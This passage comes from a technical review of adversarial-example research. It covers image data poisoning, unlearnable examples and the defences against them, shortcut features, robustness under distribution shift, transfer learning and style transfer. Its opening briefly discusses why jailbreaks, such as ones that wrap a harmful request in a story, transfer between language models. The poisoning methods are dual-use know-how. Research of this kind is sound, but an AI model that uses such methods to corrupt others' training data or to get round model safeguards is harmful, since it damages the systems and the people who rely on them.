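Even if that holds, it supports only part of the 2019 explanation. A model's representation includes everything it has learned, including patterns that people understand. A jailbreak that puts a harmful request inside a fictional story may work on many models because they have all learned to follow stories, and a person can see how the prompt works. Prompts that look like random characters are closer to image perturbations, but text has no agreed equivalent of a small change in pixel values, so it is unclear which features would count as non-robust. If shared features of some kind explain transfer, jailbreaks should transfer more between models with similar training. Showing that those features are fragile patterns that also help with ordinary tasks would require a counterpart to the relabelling experiment, in which a model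 learns something useful about ordinary text from the attacks alone.

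## Data poisoning and unlearnable examples

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the trained model performs badly. In an addendum to his *Distill* comment, Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-target experiment already implies a poisoning attack in which the attacker doesn't have to mislabel anything.

### Renaming the classes

In the fixed-target dataset, a bird picture perturbed towards "cat" has the label "cat", and a network trained on such pictures learns the faint patterns of cats. Training treats all ten outputs of the network alike, so renaming the classes in the training labels only renames the network's answers.

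If someone moves every label back by one class, the perturbed bird gets the label "bird", which matches what a person sees. The network still learns the cat patterns, but as "bird", so it calls ordinary cats birds and ordinary dogs deer. The network trained on the unshifted labels gave the true class for 43.7% of test images, so this one should give the class before the true one for 43.7% of them. An attacker could cause this by changing each CIFAR-10 training image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. Nakkiran expected the same method to work for any other reshuffling of the classes.

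The experiment also implies that the victim's accuracy would fall from 95.3% to 16.2%. The original network answered with the next class on 16.2% of test images, and after the renaming those are its only correct answers. A real victim would choose their own training settings, which could change both numbers.

### Poisons made from adversarial examples

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) tested attacks of this kind at full scale in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They ran 250 steps of PGD against a standard ResNet-18, kept the correct labels, and trained new networks on the perturbed images. They tried both untargeted attacks and class-targeted ones, which push all images of one class towards the same wrong class. The table shows the accuracy of new ResNet-18s on ordinary images.

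| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, L∞ 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted, L∞ 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, L∞ 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted, L∞ 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Random noise with the same limit of 8/255 left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 90.52%, so the poison's effect depends on the content of the perturbation. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports 8.2% accuracy with its own copy of the untargeted CIFAR-10 poison, slightly weaker than the original, which gave 6.25%.

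A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images classified 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations. For such a network, the clean photographs act as adversarial examples.

Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack had a weaker result on ImageNet because it pushed most images towards a few classes. Patterns that appear under many labels don't help a network tell the labels apart, so it doesn't learn to use them.

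Several of their results support Nakkiran's reasoning. The poisoned networks confused the same classes as the attacked network, but in reverse. For instance, the class-targeted attack pushed cats towards "frog", so a network trained on those images should call ordinary frogs cats. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with the attacked network's labels, the accuracy of a newly trained ResNet-18 rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network barely worked as poison, leaving accuracy at 81.79%, which is consistent with the robust-source control in the 2019 experiment.

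They also removed every picture of a cat from a relabelled training set. The network could still classify ordinary cats. It can only have learned to do so from the perturbations on other images, which were pictures of airplanes under their rule for choosing targets.

Fowl and colleagues also tested whether training on the relabelled images merely copies the first network's decision boundary, as in distillation. They had that network label photographs of house numbers and trained a new ResNet-18 on them. The new network reached 30.19% on CIFAR-10, far below 78.98% but three times chance. Copying may explain part of the recovery, but probably not most of it.

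The poisoning experiments are not fully independent evidence for the hypothesis, because they differ from the relabelling experiments only in the names of the classes. The experiment without cat pictures adds the most, since it shows that a network can learn a class entirely from perturbations to pictures of other objects.

### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people publish photographs that others couldn't use to train a model. Their perturbations lower the training loss, whereas an adversarial attack raises it:

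$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Huang and colleagues generate what they call error-minimising noise using the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. Training changes a network's weights in response to its errors, so an image with almost no loss barely changes them. Adding the noise to the training images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.77% to 19.93%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, accuracy fell from 60.42% to 12.20%.

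Huang and colleagues reported that noise that raises the loss doesn't stop learning when each image has its own perturbation, while Fowl and colleagues found it to be the stronger poison. The strength of the attack probably explains part of the difference. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, a single-step attack left accuracy at 76.35%, 50 steps of PGD lowered it to 16.53%, and 250 steps to 6.25%. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps. Fowl and colleagues also allowed for data augmentation when making their perturbations, and they warn that untargeted poisons vary considerably in strength between attempts.

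### Natural patterns and planted ones

A poisoner can use patterns that already predict the class or plant new ones. The two-coordinate example shows how differently the two approaches work. Each poison in the table moves every training input by an L2 distance of 0.5 and leaves the label unchanged. As before, the third coordinate has a natural spread of 0.01 and is unrelated to the class.

| Change to the training inputs | Weights of the best classifier | Accuracy on unmodified inputs |
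|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 10 | 92% |
| Towards the other class (raises the loss) | 0.95, −39.8 | 23% |
| Towards the input's own class (lowers the loss) | 1.05, 59.8 | 88% |
| Along the third coordinate, up for one class and down for the other | 1, 10, 5,000 | 52% |

When the poison pushes inputs towards the other class, the classifier learns coordinate 2 backwards and does much worse than guessing, because that coordinate predicts the class. Strengthening coordinate 2 in the correct direction only makes the classifier rely on it too much. With the planted pattern, accuracy is near chance because the classifier puts nearly all its weight on a coordinate that is only noise in natural data.

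Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, found the same order on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Perturbations towards a fixed wrong class lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.70%, while perturbations that helped a standard network recognise the correct class lowered it only to 61.35%. Adding the same random pattern to every image in a class, with a different pattern for each class, lowered it to 10.12%. They also proved, for a Gaussian model with one robust and many fragile features, that reversing the fragile features always does more damage than strengthening them.

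Huang and colleagues' noise also lowers the loss but does far more damage than 61.35% would suggest. It probably adds new patterns to the images. Tao and colleagues computed their helpful perturbations on a network already trained on ordinary photographs, whereas Huang and colleagues trained their network on the noise while creating it, so the network and the noise could settle on patterns that natural images don't contain.

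Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, offered one explanation for both kinds of poison. They trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone. It fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the perturbations from four published methods, including those of Fowl and Huang, compared with 49.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that the perturbations act as shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the label on the training images but not on new ones, and that networks are more likely to learn them because they are so simple.

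To test this, they generated clusters of random points, one cluster per class, turned them into faint blocky patterns and added these to the training images. The patterns were unrelated to the photographs, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the result reached only 13.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. So a poison can work without using any feature of natural images, and low accuracy after poisoning isn't evidence for the hypothesis. Even the 1.45% accuracy on ImageNet could in principle come from a shortcut.

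The shortcut account explains why networks learn the perturbations in preference to visible shapes, but not how they classify ordinary photographs. A network that relied on a meaningless pattern would have no reason to classify frogs as cats, or to recognise cats after relabelling. The adversarial poisons seem to be both simple and predictive. Their simplicity limits what they reveal about ordinary training, because class patterns in natural images are harder for a linear classifier to fit.

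### What a poisoned network still learns

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found an exception to Yu and colleagues' rule that these perturbations are linearly separable. Autoregressive perturbations, in which a fixed formula generates each pixel value from its neighbours, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of them, compared with 53.88% of clean images. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate them, so the pattern may only need to be simple for the attacked network, not linear.

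They also examined what the layers below the final classifier had learned. They froze these layers at each stage of poisoned training, trained a new final classifier on 5,000 clean images, and recorded the best accuracy on ordinary test images. Accuracy was 35.97% with random weights in the frozen layers, only 39.56% with layers trained on Huang and colleagues' image-specific noise, and 69.99% with layers trained on Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poison.

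This fits the hypothesis, because the adversarial poison should teach a network real features with the wrong labels, and a new classifier only has to correct the labels. But random patterns added class by class gave 66.79%, nearly as much, with no real features in the perturbations. The two cases differ in how the layers changed during training. With random patterns, the layers were most useful in the first few passes through the data, before the network came to depend on the pattern, and then got worse. With the adversarial poison, they kept improving throughout training, even as the network's own accuracy fell below chance.

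Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also conclude that a poison can fail to protect someone's pictures even when it appears to work, because a model with low test accuracy may still have learned something from them.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training is a natural defence because the original photograph lies within the poisoner's budget of the poisoned one. If δ is the poison and its size is at most ε, an attacker with the same budget could add −δ and restore the original. The worst permitted change must therefore raise the loss at least as far as its value on the original image:

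$$L(\theta, x, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta'\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta+\delta', y)$$

Tao and colleagues proved in their main theorem that lowering the average adversarial loss on poisoned images lowers an upper bound on the average ordinary loss on clean ones. The defender doesn't need to know how the poisoner made the perturbations, only how large they can be.

In their Gaussian model, suppose every fragile feature has a mean of η in its own class and all features have the same variance. The poisoner can shift each feature by 2η, which makes its mean −η or 3η. A robust linear classifier with the same budget shrinks each mean toward zero by 2η. It gives the reversed features no weight because their means are smaller than 2η in magnitude. The strengthened features keep a mean of η, which gives them almost the weight they would have had without the poison.

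Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared adversarial training at L∞ 8/255 with orthogonal projection, a defence that needs less computation. Orthogonal projection fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images, then removes the ten directions the classifier relies on, one per class, before training the network. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Poison | Standard training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
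|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Adversarial examples (Fowl) | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Error-minimising, one per image (Huang) | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
| Random pattern per class | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| One changed pixel per class | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| One changed pixel plus class-wise error-minimising noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

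Adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy lost to poisons within its perturbation budget, whether their patterns are natural or planted, so its success doesn't show which kind a poison contains. Projection works best on a pattern shared by a whole class and does little against adversarial examples.

Changing one pixel by a large amount defeats adversarial training because the change is far outside the L∞ budget, so the theorem doesn't apply. Smaller mismatches also reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues raised their noise to 24/255 and kept the defender's budget at 8/255, accuracy fell to 79%, from about 85% with matched budgets. A defender's budget that is too large also lowers accuracy somewhat.

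The main drawback of adversarial training is that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and the loss can be much larger on other datasets than on CIFAR-10. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% after adversarial training, so a company that wanted an accurate model might do better to look for other images.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise designed to survive adversarial training by lowering its loss. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% accuracy on the resulting dataset by changing the adversarial training settings, so the protection depended on how the model was trained.

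### Mixed data and pretrained models

Most of these experiments poison every training image and train a network from scratch, but people who scrape pictures from the internet would usually have clean images too. When Huang and colleagues made 80% of CIFAR-10 unlearnable, adding those images to the clean 20% raised a network's accuracy only slightly, from 84.30% to 86.85%.

The same study made the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset unlearnable. A network trained on the dataset recognised those 50 people in 16% of their clean photographs, and everyone else in 86%. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned how to compare faces in general from the other people's photographs.

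Some newer methods aim to make a model trained on both clean and unlearnable data less accurate than one trained on the clean data alone. The method in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tries to do this by raising the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. In one test, training on the clean half of a dataset gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the unlearnable half lowered this to 69.68%. A trainer who checked accuracy on clean images would notice the drop and could discard the unlearnable images, which may be all that their owner wants.

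Pretraining is a harder problem for the protection. Developers now commonly start from a network already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on protected versions of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on clean images gave 84.10% accuracy, and Huang and colleagues' noise reduced this to 61.82%. Of the five other published methods tested, one gave 82.72% and only one came below 50%, with 23.17% on the ResNet-18 but 71.42% on a ResNet-50. The protection gradually returned as Li, Xu and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones.

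Their explanation is that a pretrained network already has features that connect the visible content with the label, so it has less need for a shortcut. They propose BAIT, which trains each class's perturbation to override the picture, so that even a pretrained network should classify a cat with the "truck" perturbation as "truck". Fine-tuning on these images gave 14.40% accuracy with the ResNet-18 and between 14.82% and 22.14% with three other architectures. The main comparison doesn't include Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poison, so it doesn't show whether poisons based on natural patterns survive pretraining better than those based on planted patterns.

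*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also tests unlearnable examples on pretrained networks, varying which layers stay frozen during fine-tuning. Researchers are still discussing why unlearnable examples work, and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes an explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

BAIT improves on earlier methods, but its perturbations are tied to classes, and orthogonal projection removed class-wise patterns most easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that an owner can't change a photograph after publishing it, so its protection has to withstand every training method developed later.

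## How robust and non-robust features fare on new data

Networks trained on poisoned images do badly on ordinary photographs because the pattern that went with the label in training is missing or misleading there. Unpoisoned datasets contain such patterns too. If most training pictures of cows show grass, a network can treat grass as evidence for "cow" and then misclassify a cow on a beach. Grass is then a shortcut, as a poisoner's pattern can be, and researchers also call it a spurious feature because it has nothing to do with whether the animal is a cow.

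People often merge shortcuts with non-robust features, since both raise accuracy on the test set and both cause failures later. But the failures come about differently. Non-robust features fail under small, targeted changes. Grass fails when circumstances change, yet no L2 change of 0.5 turns a pasture into sand, so by the 2019 definitions grass is a robust feature. The two properties can combine in four ways:

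| | Still predicts the class in new circumstances | Stops predicting the class in new circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Survives every small change | The outline of a cow | The grass around the cow |
| A small change can reverse it | The fine texture of an animal's coat | A single pixel that encodes the label |

The coat texture is hypothetical, because nobody has isolated a pattern of this kind in CIFAR-10, but there is indirect evidence that such patterns exist. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on fixed-target images, and it was as accurate on CIFAR-10.1, whose images come from a slightly different distribution, as on the original test set.

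*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) cites, as a simple example, a version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel gives away the digit. A network trained on these images can ignore the digit's shape and fail once the pixel is gone. Whether this feature is robust depends on the norm. For a white pixel on a black background, erasing it and lighting another takes an L2 change of 1.41, but an L∞ attack needs a budget of at least 0.5.

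The two-coordinate example shows why a classifier's resistance to attack doesn't predict its resistance to changes in the data. Suppose one coordinate stops predicting the class in new data, so that its average is zero in both classes while its spread within each class stays the same. The robust classifier in the table was trained at ε ≈ 0.285.

| Classifier | Same distribution | Coordinate 1 stops predicting | Coordinate 2 stops predicting |
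|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| Robust | 86% | 53% | 84% |

The robust classifier relies almost entirely on coordinate 1, which helps if coordinate 2 stops being predictive on new data. If coordinate 1 stops being predictive instead, the classifier's accuracy drops almost to chance.

### Superficial statistics

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in their *Distill* comment that the hypothesis is a special case of a principle that researchers already accepted about distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from its training data. The principle is that models fail under shift because they rely on superficial statistics, correlations that help on data like the training data but that people may not use or notice. Hendrycks and Gilmer saw adversarial examples as the worst case of a shift, and argued that researchers should study shifts in general, not only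 small gradient perturbations.

Their evidence comes from work by Yin, Gilmer and colleagues. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The team trained and tested a network on ImageNet photographs that kept only the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. It classified more than 50% of the images correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50 on complete photographs. The filtered pictures are almost invisible to people unless their pixel values are rescaled. Networks that received only low frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, still classified more than 30% correctly.

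This result shows that fine detail contains a lot of information about the class. It doesn't show that a network trained on complete photographs uses that information, because the researchers trained a separate network on the filtered photographs. The relabelling experiments are better evidence that networks use fine detail, because the visible shapes were also available in those experiments.

A second test measured networks' sensitivity by adding one wave pattern at a time, with an L2 size of 4, to CIFAR-10 test images. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at the higher frequencies but made the network somewhat more sensitive at the lowest ones. Training on images with random Gaussian noise had much the same effect. When the team added stronger noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard network's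 error rate was less than half that of the other two. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) also credits Tsuzuku and Sato with finding this contrast between standard and adversarially trained networks.

Hendrycks and Gilmer concluded that adversarially trained networks are not robust in any general sense and only rely on different superficial statistics. They reported that adversarial training lowered accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%, but they may have attached these numbers to the wrong kind of damage. Yin and colleagues give the same numbers, 85.66% and 55.29%, for the most severe loss of contrast in CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. They attribute the underlying comparison to Ford and colleagues. Their own standard network scored 74.3% under the most severe fog and 90.0% averaged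 over the five levels of fog, neither of which matches 85.7%. The possible error doesn't affect Hendrycks and Gilmer's argument, because adversarial training lowered accuracy under both fog and reduced contrast, and both mostly alter low frequencies.

Sensitivity to low frequencies does not fully explain why fog lowers accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations that other researchers had chosen to improve ordinary accuracy, worked better. It helped against nearly every kind of damage that Yin and colleagues tested.

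Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result as another case of models learning from patterns that mean nothing to people. They disputed only how familiar the idea was, saying that researchers had mostly blamed sensitivity to noise on defects in models, such as decision boundaries that lie too close to the data, and had expected better models to remove it. They agreed that small perturbations are a tiny part of the changes models should withstand, and added that any other useful features that people can't understand would support their thesis.

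The 2019 hypothesis and the general principle both start from the observation that training rewards any correlation that predicts the label. The hypothesis also includes the claim that an attacker can put one class's predictive patterns into a picture of another class by changing the pixels very slightly. Grass may help a model predict "cow", but it can't be added to a picture with such a small change. Fog damages the pixel values that a feature depends on. In a photo of a cow on a beach, the pixels are undamaged, but the background is misleading.

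### Adversarial training and backgrounds

If adversarial training removes fragile features, a network has to rely more on whatever robust ones remain, including robust shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this effect in a linear model and then in image networks. In the model, a number Y depends only on a set of core features. Spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add nothing once the core ones are known. For Gaussian data and a predictor with weights θ, the average worst-case squared error is

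$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80, \quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the average squared error on unmodified inputs, and ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm from Goh's formula. With no attacker, the expression equals σ_θ², and the best predictor gives the spurious features no weight. When there is an attacker, a predictor with somewhat more error can be better if its dual norm is smaller.

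Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. A linear model with a weight of 1 on the core feature alone has a weight vector of L2 length 1. Putting a weight of 0.5 on each feature gives the same predictions on that data but shortens the vector to 0.71. This reduces an L2 attacker's effect on the output by 29%, so adversarial training against L2 attacks favours using the spurious feature as well.

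Against L∞ attacks, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so there is no advantage. The advantage returns if the spurious feature has a larger scale. For example, if its values are three times as large, a weight of one third contributes the same amount to the output, and the attacker's effect falls by two thirds. A background that fills most of the picture is plausibly a large-scale feature.

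Moayeri and colleagues solved the problem numerically for five features, two of them core, and found that the share of weight on spurious features grew with the L2 budget. When they disrupted the spurious correlations, a model using all the features did consistently worse than one using only the core features. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which fits backgrounds better than, say, the colour of an object.

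They tested 20 ImageNet networks, ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s adversarially trained with five L2 and five L∞ budgets, against standard ones. Three of the tests concern backgrounds:

- ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. Adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy here than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-C, which damages pictures with noise and blur but leaves objects in their usual settings, there was no such extra loss.
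- ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from the same class or from a random one. Switching to random backgrounds cost the standard ResNet-50 9.7% of its accuracy, and the ResNet-50 trained at L2 ε = 5 lost 18.9%.
- Waterbirds pastes birds onto land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The gap between matching and mismatched test pictures was larger than the standard network's for all ten L2-trained networks and for six of the ten L∞-trained ones.

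The ObjectNet result is the weakest evidence of the three, because an unusual viewpoint changes an object's outline as well as its surroundings, and the outline is not a shortcut. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds change only the background, and their results agree with the theory, including the stronger effect of L2 training. The researchers acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why L∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on the background.

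They also planted a shortcut by tinting most CIFAR-10 images of five classes red and most images of the other five green, adding 0.25 to one colour channel. The tint has an L2 size of up to 8, sixteen times the usual attack budget of 0.5, so an attacker can't remove it. Networks trained in the standard way were more accurate under attack when the training data had a stronger link between tint and class, as long as the test images kept the tint.

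Moayeri and colleagues present their findings as in tension with the idea, which they attribute to Ilyas and colleagues among others, that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features. But Ilyas and colleagues wrote about patterns that small changes can reverse, and an image's background isn't such a pattern. Moayeri and colleagues allow that their spurious features may differ from the ones in earlier work. Their results fit the 2019 hypothesis well, because a network that can no longer use fragile patterns uses robust ones more, whether or not those will hold on new data.

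*Natural Jammers* found that robust networks can also do better than standard ones on some ordinary images. As in the two-coordinate example, which network does better depends on which features fail.

### Reusing robust networks for other tasks

New data may also come with a new task. In transfer learning, engineers take a network trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and adapt it to a smaller one. Fixed-feature transfer freezes the network and trains only a new linear classifier on its last-layer outputs, while full-network transfer continues training all the weights. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, so one would expect adversarially trained networks, which tend to be less accurate on ImageNet, to do worse.

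Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite on most of 12 image classification tasks, which included aircraft models, bird species, textures and CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two wider versions of the ResNet-50, each in the standard way and adversarially with nine L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. For each task they chose the best network and budget with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another.

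In fixed-feature transfer, the best robust network beat the best standard one on all 12 tasks. The gain was 21.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 14.2 on CIFAR-10. On the other ten tasks it averaged 2.7 points, and it was below 0.3 on textures, flowers and pets. In full-network transfer, the robust networks were ahead on nine tasks, level on one and slightly behind on two, with a largest gain of 3.0 points. The best robust network was also a better starting point than the standard one for object detection and for marking the outlines of objects.

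In full-network transfer, the best perturbation budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other tasks. An L2 change of 3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture moves each pixel value by about two brightness steps, similar to a change of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained ones, retraining zero to nine of the last blocks of layers and varying the number of training images for the new task. They fine-tuned 14,400 networks on six tasks. The network trained at L2 ε = 3 did best overall, but they tried no other L2 budget. The table shows accuracy after they retrained three blocks.

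| New task | 100 images: standard | 100 images: robust (L2 3) | All images: standard | All images: robust (L2 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 23.5% | 37.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 34.3% | 51.8% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 68.7% | 83.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 66.1% | 71.8% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5% | 51.9% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
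| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% | 8.5% | 78.5% | 79.2% |

The advantage is large when there are few training images and almost disappears when there are many. When all the images were used, a network trained from scratch beat both of them on house numbers, Japanese characters and digits, so the practical benefit is mainly for people with little data.

Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found that a standard ImageNet network was more accurate on ordinary CIFAR images than a robust one. Utrera and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's L∞ budget. Their own results partly support this, since the network trained at L∞ 8/255 was less accurate than the standard one on CIFAR-100 with 3,200 or more training images. But Salman and colleagues found that a network trained at the same L∞ budget beat a standard one by 21 points in fixed-feature transfer to CIFAR-100. How much of the network is retrained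 seems to matter as much as the norm.

### Are robust features more general?

Utrera and colleagues suggest that adversarial training keeps features that don't depend on the peculiarities of the source data, so the network loses accuracy on ImageNet and gains it elsewhere. If fragile features were useful only within ImageNet, removing them should not reduce accuracy on any new task. Salman and colleagues' fixed-feature results for individual networks don't fit this prediction.

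| New task | ResNet-50: standard | ResNet-50: ε = 0.01 | ResNet-50: ε = 3 | Four times as wide: standard | Four times as wide: ε = 0.01 | Four times as wide: ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 94.8% | 79.8% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 60.1% | 79.4% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 35.7% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 48.9% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 50.7% | 39.9% |
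| Food | 65.5% | 65.4% | 58.9% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |

The ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ε = 3 loses 11 points of accuracy on bird species and nearly seven on food. Some of what adversarial training discards must therefore be useful beyond ImageNet, though it may not all be non-robust features. Salman and colleagues attribute the pattern to how fine the distinctions between classes are. If two classes differ only slightly, a network trained to ignore changes of that size can't tell them apart.

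The researchers had to enlarge the small CIFAR images to ImageNet's size, which leaves them blurred. To test whether the blur matters, they shrank the images for all 12 tasks to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Robust networks then had a similar advantage on the other tasks as on CIFAR. On food, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 went from 6.6 points behind the standard one to ten points ahead. On Caltech-101, a collection of 101 kinds of object, it went from 1.5 points behind to 22 ahead. The standard network loses more from the blurring, presumably because it relies more on fine detail.

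Resolution therefore explains much of the largest gains. It also affects how to interpret the results of Utrera and colleagues, whose six tasks all use images 28 or 32 pixels wide. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) had already reported that robust networks pay less attention to fine textures and are helpful as pretrained models particularly on low-resolution datasets. The explanation that fragile patterns fail to transfer when the new images don't contain them agrees with the 2019 hypothesis, but it is narrower than a claim that robust features are more general.

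The results for the widest network suggest another cause. Training it at ε = 0.01 raised its accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-100 and 4 to 8 on the other tasks in the table, though its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. A change of 0.01 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture moves each value by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. An adversary this weak can hardly have forced the network to give up its non-robust features. Either tiny perturbations strongly regularise very wide networks, or the standard network's training run was unusually poor for transfer. Repeated runs could test the second explanation.

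Much of the gain outside CIFAR in the headline comparison comes from that network. For the ordinary ResNet-50, even the best of the nine budgets raised accuracy by less than one point, or not at all, on six of the ten remaining tasks. Robustness still has some effect of its own. When Salman and colleagues trained six other architectures at ε = 3, ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy closely (R² = 0.97), and the three most accurate of them beat their standard versions on CIFAR-10 despite scoring 11 to 17 points lower on ImageNet.

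Utrera and colleagues found that training the source network on images with random noise also improved transfer, though by less than adversarial training did. They suggest that a bias towards shapes over textures may help too. Their robust network scored 20.1% on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings, against 11.4% for the standard one. But Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks transferred better than networks trained on stylised images to ignore texture, so a bias against texture isn't the whole explanation.

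These results don't conflict with those of Moayeri and colleagues, because the two kinds of test measure different things. ObjectNet tests a finished classifier, which fails if it depends on backgrounds that have changed. Transfer learning fits a new classifier to the new data, so it can ignore a background feature that no longer helps and use whatever else the network represents. A network can therefore have more useful features for a new task and still do worse at its original task when the backgrounds change.

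### Style transfer

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. The usual method changes an image by gradient descent until its activations in a network match the photograph's (the content loss) and the statistics of its early-layer activations match the painting's (the style loss). This works well with VGG networks but very badly with ResNets, which had puzzled researchers. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, started from the plot in which Ilyas and colleagues compared how readily five architectures learn a ResNet-50's non-robust features. He found that style transfer improved when he used an adversarially trained ResNet, even though it had not been trained for style transfer.

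To explain VGG's success, Engstrom and colleagues turned to the robustness of its early layers, which may also help to explain why attacks made on VGG networks transfer so well. For a layer with output f, they measured

$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \|f(x') - f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

where x′ ranges over small changes to x₁, and a lower value means a more robust layer. AlexNet, an older network, also has robust early layers by this measure. It worked for style transfer too, though it left checkerboard patterns in the pictures.

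With the style loss computed from one layer at a time, the robust ResNet worked with any layer, even the last, while VGG and AlexNet worked with their early layers and failed with the later, fragile ones. The fragile layers probably fail because gradient descent can match their statistics with changes too small to see, so the loss falls without the picture taking on the style. Matching the painting in a robust layer requires visible changes. The choice of network for the content loss hardly mattered, and a standard ResNet was good enough.

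The evidence is informal, because the researchers judged the pictures by eye and compared only a few networks. Varying the layer within one network is still a better test than comparing VGG with ResNet, which differ in many other ways. The result is about how robust a layer's output is, whether or not the fragile part predicts a class, so bugs in the early layers of a ResNet would spoil style transfer just as non-robust features would.

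## Whether robustness has to come from human priors

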